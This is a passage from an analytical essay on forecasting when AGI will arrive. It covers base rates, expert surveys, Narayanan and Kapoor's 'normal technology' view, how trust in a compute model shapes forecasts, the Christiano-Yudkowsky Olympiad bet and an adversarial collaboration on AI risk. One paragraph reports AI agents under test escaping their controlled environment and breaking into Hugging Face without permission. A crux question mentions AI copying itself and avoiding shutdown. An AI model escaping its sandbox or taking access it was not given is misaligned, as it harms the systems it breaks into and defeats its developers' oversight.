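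Yudkowsky had objected that a base rate must come from similar cases, and it's hard to say what is similar to AGI. A comment on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should apply to other ambitious goals, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life indefinitely. Davidson had considered this. If scientists are trying to build ten such technologies and each has a 4% chance by 2036, we should expect 0.4 of them to succeed by then on average, which isn't absurd. But at the optimistic 12% we should expect more than one, which gives him reason to prefer a lower probability.

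The forecaster must also decide how to measure the time that has passed. The count could start in about 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then. If every year since then counts equally as a failed attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.22%, even with p at 1/300. But technology changed very slowly in ancient times, so those years should count for less than recent ones. When Davidson weighted each year by how much the economy grew, the chance rose to 2.7%.

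The same choice matters even more for Hanson's growth modes. The economy has changed mode twice in two million years, a rate of one in a million per year, which gives a 0.003% chance over the next thirty years. But each of the earlier modes lasted about eight doublings of world output, and at Hanson's pace of one doubling every 15 years, thirty years is two doublings. Counting doublings instead of years therefore gives a chance of more than 20%. Two transitions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a sceptic who cites the once-in-a-million-years rate is using the measure that makes AGI look least likely.

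This is the main reply to anyone who uses economic history against short timelines. Growth itself has accelerated, so a low rate of change in the distant past is a poor guide to the next few decades. Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy sets out both sides. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, but growth is much faster now than it was 300 or 10,000 years ago. A forecaster who starts the graph in 1900 expects more of the same, while one who starts it at the invention of farming has reason to expect another acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. (Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name.)

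A smooth curve of accelerating growth can mislead too. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to human population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had to slow before then. Economists raise a similar doubt about models in which AI replaces all human labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that these models need very exact conditions. If doubling the machines and AI workers even slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually slows, and if it more than doubles output, growth rises towards infinity. So past acceleration is a good reason not to rule out another jump, but it doesn't show that one is coming.

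### What experts and superforecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), published in June, reports their answers from April and May about when AGI would arrive. FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

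The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' median answers together gives an overall chance of only about 40% by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s, so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be slightly too strong. These figures are still far higher than Davidson's prior, which gives 20% by 2100. Experts also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

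The question is also worded a little oddly, because respondents have to predict what the panel will agree on. A respondent might expect the technology in 2045 but think the panel will argue for years about whether it counts. Commenters on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* criticised an earlier question for mixing up predictions about the world with predictions about other people's opinions, and FRI revised its report.

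FRI also asked panelists to compare AI with past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's, which in Hanson's terms would mean a new growth mode. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates of AI's impact since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much.

Both groups have good reason to raise their estimates further, because they have underestimated AI before. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI did so in July 2025. In the 2026 survey, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts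 and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

These mistakes affect how much trust a base rate deserves, though they don't translate directly into an error in the AGI date, because winning a maths competition is much less than doing every desk job. Someone who had given the Olympiad result a 50% chance assigned it about 22 times the probability that superforecasters did. That is nearly the factor of 24 by which the odds at 50% exceed the odds at 4%. It is unfair to judge forecasters by one surprise picked out afterwards, and a good record on maths competitions doesn't make someone right about AGI. A fairer test would compare base-rate forecasts with compute-based ones on a long list of questions written in advance.

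## The objection that there is no single event to date

Chollet, Davidson and the experts in FRI's survey disagree about when AGI will arrive, but they all treat its arrival as an event that can be dated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, instead expect AI to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades and through a huge number of small adjustments, none of which would count as the moment AI arrived.

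*AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out this view. In the essay, "normal" means that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than it resembles a new species.

### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give each stage its own measure of progress and its own obstacles:

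| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
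| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising companies, changing laws and norms |

The slides compare the last stage to the electrification of factories. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor, which helped little. The big improvements came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine. They would have needed to rebuild even if the motors had been better.

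A training run belongs to the first stage, so making it faster or cheaper does not directly affect the other three. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the later stages slow down the first, because AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra gives the example of a self-driving car. It has to be driven in real traffic for its failures to be discovered, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

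Suppose that AI needs five more rounds of improvement, and that each takes one year of development and three years of use in the real world. The whole process takes 20 years. If AI makes development ten times faster, it still takes 15.5 years. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

The example assumes that each round must wait for the one before. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions the reply that an AI that became superhuman at programming might pick up general skills, such as planning, and need much less feedback in other fields. If one round of deployment were enough instead of five, the 20 years would shrink to eight.

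### Why they say AGI is not a milestone

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion and the bomb changed the world at once. *AGI is not a milestone*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, argues that the arrival of AGI will not be obvious and its effects will not be immediate.

They consider three kinds of definition. The first is based on effects, like OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They think such a definition describes the state of the world more than the AI. Whether a system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on patients, so nobody can settle the question in a laboratory. The second kind asks whether a system thinks as people do, which nobody knows how to observe. The third uses test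 scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful.

People disagree about whether new models are AGI, which supports one part of the objection, that we won't all know AGI when we see it. In 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. In the 2026 interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk notes that Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, has argued we may already have something like AGI. Microsoft's rights under a contract with OpenAI once depended on whether OpenAI declared AGI. According to the blogger natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032.

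Crossing a threshold can matter a great deal even if people disagree about when it happened. Historians argue about when the industrial revolution began, though it transformed the world. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely mostly on their other claim, that crossing the threshold will have no sudden impact.

LeCun also objects that "general intelligence" doesn't name a real property. He says human intelligence is highly specialised, and seems general only because we don't notice the problems we can't conceive of. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be good at everything, but Hassabis thinks brains can learn an extremely wide range of things.

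LeCun may well be right that human intelligence is specialised, but a forecaster can drop the word "general" and ask when AI will be able to do everything people do at a desk. He also says that language models won't reach human-level AI, so he evidently has some target in mind.

### Why a later date would misreport the view

In a 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Recording them as people with long timelines would therefore be misleading. They didn't think people should adopt their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or abandon it if a breakthrough came the next day.

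They also expect AI to become very capable. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as predicting that AI will do any task in the economy that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, such as deciding what needs doing next. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objects that he seems to foresee AI that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to, and that this does not sound normal.

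Suppose a compute-anchored model predicts that a developer could afford to train AGI in 2032, and a person with the normal-technology view expects the economy to be transformed around 2057. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, a user would have to raise the training requirement by almost 26 orders of magnitude to move the model's date to 2057. The model would then imply that nobody could train AGI for another three decades, which the person doesn't believe.

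The model would also respond to the wrong evidence for someone who thinks there is no single event to date. If computation suddenly became ten times cheaper, the model's date would be about a year earlier, but this person's forecast would hardly change. If governments allowed AI to prescribe medicines without a doctor, the person might expect faster change, but the model has no input for that.

A modeller could add a delay:

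date of impact = date of affordable training + time for adoption.

An input for the delay between training and adoption would improve Cotra's model too, because she defines transformative AI by its effects but calculates the date of a training run. Someone who thinks adoption will take 25 years could enter 25 without changing the training requirement.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that a single delay needs a definite start and end. They expect the gap between capable AI and useful products to differ enormously between industries, and they think governments and companies can lengthen or shorten it. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI becoming superintelligent within a few years, has pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor declined because they think human choices could lead to radically different futures. A modeller who wanted a probability for each year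 would have to invent most of the numbers.

### Dates without events

A forecaster can answer this objection by choosing something measurable to date, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. *AGI is not a milestone* says that a qualitative change in the growth rate of GDP is "a good proxy" for any fundamental change in the economy. Davidson's definition of transformative AI uses this measure, with growth of 20–30% a year. The question of which year world output will first grow by 20% has a clear answer, even if the answer is never. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even 10% growth far from certain, because the slowest sectors would hold back the rest. For this target, their view does amount to a late date or none, but a compute-anchored model leaves out their reasons.

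The share of tasks that AI has automated is harder to use. When a machine takes over a task, the task gets cheaper and people move to other work, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the list in advance. For example, machines in rich countries now do most of the work that farm labourers did in 1800. A historian with good enough records could name the year in which the machines' share passed half, though probably nobody noticed anything special about that year. A forecast of this kind can be meaningful even if there is no event of the sort that Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

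The forecast date also depends heavily on the choice of target. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The easier question requires a single system that can pass a type of Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and a school maths exam, and learn an old video game. The harder one has a longer Turing test and tougher exams, and also requires the system to direct a robot to assemble a model car.

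If a definition requires several abilities, its date is the date of the last one to arrive:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Adding a requirement can therefore delay the date but never bring it forward. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes another test that needs a robot, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. A language model that could do every desk job could still fail this test.

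The two Metaculus medians are just over four years apart. At the measured growth rate of effective compute, that gap corresponds to a training requirement about 20,000 times larger. FRI's experts gave a median of 2050, if AGI arrives this century, for a definition that covers nearly every desk job and limits the cost. Some of the gap between that date and the Metaculus medians must come from asking different people, but two forecasters who seem decades apart may be answering different questions. A compute-anchored model can express this kind of disagreement because each target can have its own training requirement.

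### What the adoption figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may hardly use it. Narayanan reports in his slides that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, or about a quarter for each hour of use. If people used AI for every working hour with the same benefit, output would rise by a quarter, but only once. That is a big gain, but much less than the growth in Davidson's definition. A future system that did whole jobs by itself could have a far larger effect.

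According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically. Users were slow to change their habits, but a developer could make the change for them with a single update. Changing a hospital's procedures is much harder, and the number of people using reasoning doesn't measure what they gained from it.

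Figures for companies also suggest gradual adoption. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, 2026) use a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At a constant pace, 90% of firms would be using AI after about 11 more years, or about nine if adoption followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Either would be quick for a general-purpose technology, though not sudden. But the survey counts a café that uses a chatbot for its menus the same as a bank that automates half its work, and a better product could speed up adoption.

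McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if companies had bought the technology before learning how to use it. It could also happen if AI made firms more productive but competition passed the savings to customers. The data are self-reported and concern the AI of 2025 and 2026.

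The best evidence on the other side is AI companies' revenue. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology argued that it has grown faster than almost any before it, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably underestimating diffusion. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), cited an unnamed source who said Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), also cited unnamed sources, who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's figure was a little over $20 billion in 2025.

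Together these come to about $135 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1% of world output. If the total tripled every year, it would pass 10% of today's world output in about four years. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to level off long before that, and a few years of rapid growth can't show who is right. Revenue also measures spending, which may come from a few firms using AI very heavily. That would explain how revenue could grow so fast while the Census figure rose by only four points.

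### Effects that don't wait for adoption

Slow adoption by ordinary firms gives no protection against someone who uses AI to attack them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for new laws. On misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their case on jobs but not on risks.

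Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do, and say we can keep its power limited as its capability grows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had allowed them to do. They can blame a badly built test, but the case shows that capable AI can sometimes take access that its developers meant to withhold.

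AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers to adopt it. If this made AI improve much faster, as in Davidson's model, other firms' adoption figures would give little warning. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including the cost of computation and the need for real-world data. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he still doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone suddenly out of work.

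## What a shared model achieves when one side rejects it

A critic who rejects Cotra's model can still choose a value for every input in her spreadsheet, and her defenders can then argue about where their own values differ. This usually does little to bring the two sides to agreement, because the critic doesn't believe the spreadsheet's output even after choosing all the inputs.

### Why agreeing on parameters barely helps

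Imagine two forecasters, Alice and Bob, who want the probability of AGI by some date. Each of them runs the same compute-anchored model and gets an answer, M. Each also has an estimate, O, based on everything else they know. Their trust in the model, w, is the probability they give to affordable computation really setting the date. Then

forecast = w × M + (1 − w) × O.

Suppose Alice gives the model 80% weight. With her parameters it yields a probability of 50%, and her other reasoning yields 20%, so her forecast is 44%. Bob gives the model only 10% weight. With his parameters it yields 40%, and his other reasoning yields 5%, so his forecast is 8.5%. Their forecasts differ by 35.5 percentage points.

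Suppose they argue for a month about chip prices, brains and algorithms, and Alice wins every argument. Bob adopts all her parameters, so his model also gives 50%. His forecast rises to 9.5%, and the gap between their forecasts is still 34.5 points.

| What Bob accepts from Alice | Bob's forecast | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5% | 35.5 points |
| Her parameters | 9.5% | 34.5 points |
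| Her estimate from other reasoning | 22% | 22 points |
| Her trust in the model | 33% | 11 points |
| Her trust and her parameters | 41% | 3 points |

A change in the model's answer moves a person's forecast by that change multiplied by their trust in the model. Alice's parameters raise the answer by ten points, which raises Bob's forecast by one point if his trust is 10% and by eight points if it is 80%. She should therefore argue about trust before chip prices. She might also ask how he arrived at 5% without the model, since that estimate makes up 90% of the weight in his forecast and they haven't discussed it.

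### What they gain anyway

The exercise can at least show Alice and Bob where they part ways. A compute-based forecast of AGI rests on several premises, and Alice can go through them in order until Bob says no. The critics in this dispute stop at different places:

| Premise | Critic who objects here | What faster growth in effective compute does to that critic's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI's arrival is an event with a date | Narayanan and Kapoor | Very little, since they expect adoption to set the pace |
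| Growth in computation sets the date | Byrnes | Almost nothing, since he thinks developers already have enough |
| Biology shows roughly how much computation AGI needs | Yudkowsky | Brings AGI closer, by an amount he won't estimate |
| Cotra's growth rates were about right | Alexander | Brings AGI closer by years |

Only Alexander's complaint is mainly about a wrong number. The others think Cotra asked the wrong question or used evidence that can't answer it. These complaints are easy to confuse because people who reject the whole approach often criticise its numbers too. To tell them apart, Alice can ask Bob whether his forecast would change if a disputed number were a thousand times larger or smaller. If it wouldn't, she can stop collecting evidence about that number.

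Filling in the model also leaves a record that other people can score. Cotra wrote down her growth rates, so anyone can compare them with Epoch AI's measurements without first deciding whether computation determines the date. Bob's entries can be checked too. If he says in advance that the model would give 40% with the right inputs, and something later raises his trust in the model to 50%, his forecast should rise from 8.5% to 22.5% (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%), and Alice can fairly ask him why if it doesn't.

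### Why Bob's 40% is not a belief

Bob's 40% is conditional on a premise he thinks is probably false. Someone who saw only the two spreadsheets would think he and Alice were ten points apart. Someone who quoted him as giving AGI a 40% chance would be reporting almost five times his real forecast. An average of many people's settings can mislead in the same way, because it leaves out how much each person trusts the result.

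Suppose Bob thinks, as Byrnes does, that AGI requires a new learning algorithm, and Alice asks him to assume that only computation is lacking. His answer may not have a definite meaning, because he can meet her request in two ways. He could imagine that language models turn out to be enough after all, in which case he might enter a very high requirement and get a distant date. Or he could imagine that somebody has already found the algorithm, in which case Byrnes's own figures put the requirement below what developers used years ago, which gives a date in the past. Bob's number can't mean much until Alice tells him how the premise came to be true.

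Bob's 40% is conditional on computation setting the date, so nobody can score it if he is right to reject that premise. His unconditional 8.5% can be checked against what happens either way.

Karnofsky conceded that Cotra's report gives no reason to abandon a short timeline held on other grounds. His case against short timelines would be that nobody has given strong arguments for them and that such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof, neither of which comes from the report's model.

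This concession doesn't fit well with Alice and Bob's averaging. Suppose a third forecaster, Carol, gets 70% from her other reasoning and gives half her weight to a model that gives 50%. Her average is 60%, which moves her forecast later. If she instead treats the model's date as a soft upper bound, the 50% is only a minimum, and she stays at 70%. Karnofsky's concession makes sense if the date is an upper bound, but Cotra chose to treat her own model's output as a rough central estimate. Two people can therefore agree on every parameter and on the model's reliability, and still disagree about how to use the result.

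### The Olympiad bet

People with rival views can test them without a common model by finding an event that they expect with different probabilities and waiting to see whether it happens. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried this in November 2021, after a long argument about whether AI would advance smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students in which a gold medal takes four or five correct solutions out of six. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

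*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies announced gold-level results in July 2025. According to the statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI used an experimental language model under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. One commenter at first doubted that the announcement met the formal terms, but Christiano later confirmed the outcome, and a prediction market on the question resolved yes.

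We can measure how much this favours Yudkowsky with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave to what happened divided by the probability the other side gave:

16% / 8% = 2.

Someone who had thought the two equally credible would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, they would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano had worked this out beforehand, and promised Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, in exchange for an eighth of a bit if none did.

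The ratio compares two people's guesses about a maths contest, though, which is weak evidence for judging their views of AI. Christiano originally wrote that anyone who had given them equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. He withdrew the advice when a commenter objected that neither of them had spent much time on the question. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by something like 1.05.

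A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two guesses reflect the underlying views, and that otherwise both views imply the same 12% chance of a gold. The probability of a gold is then 12.8% under Yudkowsky's view (0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 12%) and 11.2% under Christiano's (0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 12%). The ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.14.

Christiano said in advance that the bet was a poor test of the deeper dispute, because he had never worked on automated theorem proving, the field had no clear trend to extrapolate, and he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. The contest is also a noisy test. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that a gold could mean very different things depending on which problems came up. If none of them needed much creativity,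 a medal for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, might reveal nothing new, while a medal for a language model would at least show that such models were improving.

The bet did commit Christiano to changing his mind. If AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He planned somewhat smaller changes if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. In 2025, both companies' systems failed to solve the sixth and last problem.

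The gold medal in mathematics provides almost no evidence about whether computation determines when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI requires a missing idea could have expected the medal, since a system can excel at mathematics without that idea. The medal could also have surprised someone who trusts Cotra's model, which doesn't predict performance in school mathematics. The likelihood ratio between the two views is probably close to 1.

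Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find better tests. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end of the world looked close. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

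Asking many smaller questions would avoid relying on one contest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, analyses a survey in which people predicted a year of AI progress. The survey was designed partly to track a view like that of *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. People can answer such questions without agreeing on why AI improves, as long as they agree on how to measure the answers. Six independent results that each favoured the same side by 2 to 1 would together favour it by 64 to 1. But results in AI are seldom independent, and a question can only help decide between rival views if they really imply different answers to it.

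### How little the passing years settle

Waiting to see whether AGI arrives on the forecast date is a slow way to choose between the two views. In the earlier example of a model fitted to the dates of someone waiting for an idea, ten years of doubled growth in effective compute raised the model's forecast to 50% and left the idea-based view at 29.3%.

Suppose the ten years pass without AGI. The fitted model had given this a 50% chance and the idea-based view had given it 70.7%, so the likelihood ratio is

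0.707 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4.

Someone who started at even odds would now put about 59% on the idea-based view. A single 2-to-1 result would raise that to 67%, if it tested the two views. At the same pace, reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 66 years without AGI, and effective compute would have to grow by 66 orders of magnitude in that time, which nobody could sustain. If effective compute had grown exactly as expected, the two views would have implied the same probability in every year, so waiting could never distinguish them.

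Alice and Bob would make similarly slow progress. If their date passes without AGI, Alice's trust in the model should fall only from 80% to 71%, because the model had given AGI no more than an even chance of arriving by then and her other reasoning had also given it some chance. Bob's trust should fall from 10% to 6.6%. The gap between them would narrow only from 70 points to about 65. If AGI does arrive by that date, their trust should change more, rising to 91% for Alice and 47% for Bob.

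### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why informed people disagree about the risks of AI, though not why they disagree about when AGI will arrive. In a 2022 tournament, it asked specialists and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had moved the other much. Critics suggested that the participants hadn't engaged properly, or that nobody had put the case for AI risk well.

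The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the project, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the details. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

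Participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator, where each had to summarise the other's view. They predicted whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

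Even this small movement was not all due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

The project's main task was to find cruxes, which it defined as questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe. The organisers used these estimates to calculate how far apart each pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant could expect to be once they knew the answer.

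The question that would reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned member would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it to about 19 points. Their combined probability of a "yes" was 22%, so most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned member becoming less worried after a "no".

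Another fairly good crux, closer to the dispute over compute, was whether the computation needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 16.5% chance. Both groups saw such a fall as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, but for the median pair, answering the question would remove only 1.4% of the disagreement. The effects of AI on near-term economic growth, a favourite topic in these debates, would remove almost none.

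Some answers would make the disagreement worse. The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the concerned participant in the median pair would lower their estimate from 30% to 15%. The skeptic, who gave a catastrophe one chance in a billion, wouldn't change their estimate either way.

These results don't show that evidence is useless. The skeptics started with such low probabilities that they could hardly expect big changes. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later going above 1%. Seven years is also a short part of the period up to 2100. Participants considered one crux at a time, so several surprises together might move them much further than 5%. The project was also small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly.

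Misunderstanding seems a less likely explanation, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two groups started with different worldviews. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction, as humans did to many large mammals. They also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, which skeptics generally distrusted. This disagreement is more like Bob's 10% trust than a dispute over his parameters.

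In the project's forecasts about timing, both groups were confident that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But their median forecasts for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 405 years apart, at 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned. A model that forecast only when AI would surpass humans in those domains would leave out nearly all of this disagreement.

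Academic experience with adversarial collaboration is a little more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. But academic opponents can often run an experiment together and see the result within a year or two, and nobody can test a forecast for the year 2100 that quickly.

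### Whether this is a "deep disagreement"

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disagreements cannot be resolved by argument. Ordinary arguments work because the two sides share many background beliefs and roughly agree on what would settle the matter. Fogelin called a disagreement deep when the two sides clash over that background itself. Both may be calm, consistent and well informed, and still be unable to appeal to anything the other accepts. One of his examples was abortion, where people can agree on the biology and still disagree about the moral status of a foetus.

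Parts of the timelines dispute seem to be about how to forecast. Someone who thinks a forecast should start from base rates and someone who thinks it should start from a causal model will read the same evidence differently, and each can defend their method only with arguments that its critics discount. For example, a skeptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments won't be persuaded by one that defends their use.

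But in most respects this dispute doesn't fit Fogelin's description of deep disagreement. People in a deep disagreement shouldn't be able to tell each other what evidence would change their minds, and people in this one have. Nearly all of them also accept that a forecaster who keeps assigning low probabilities to things that happen has gone wrong somewhere. Christiano named the evidence that would count against him and, when it appeared, confirmed the outcome. Byrnes has said that a language model that founded and grew a company by itself would refute him. Even the skeptics in the institute's project would raise their median tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found the abilities in question.

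The main obstacle to resolving the disagreement is therefore time. Both sides accept a way of testing forecasts, but it may take decades to work, and they have to make decisions before then. Forecasting methods can have track records, just as forecasters can. If forecasters who start from base rates consistently beat those who use causal models on hundreds of technology questions, that would be a good reason to change methods, even for someone unconvinced by the philosophical arguments.

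Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates is closer to Fogelin's case. If he thinks that stating a probability makes his judgement worse, he won't see scoring stated probabilities as a fair test of it. But he made an exception for the Olympiad, and that forecast did well. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to give probabilities for radically different futures, but they accept economic growth as a measure, so critics can check their view against it.

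*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the economist Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical prior beliefs can't disagree once they have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality. This result doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, even if they know each other's forecasts, because they started with different trust in the model. The paper also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. The theorem gives Alice a reason to ask where Bob's starting point came from, but it doesn't require either of them to adopt the other's.

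### Agreeing on what to do

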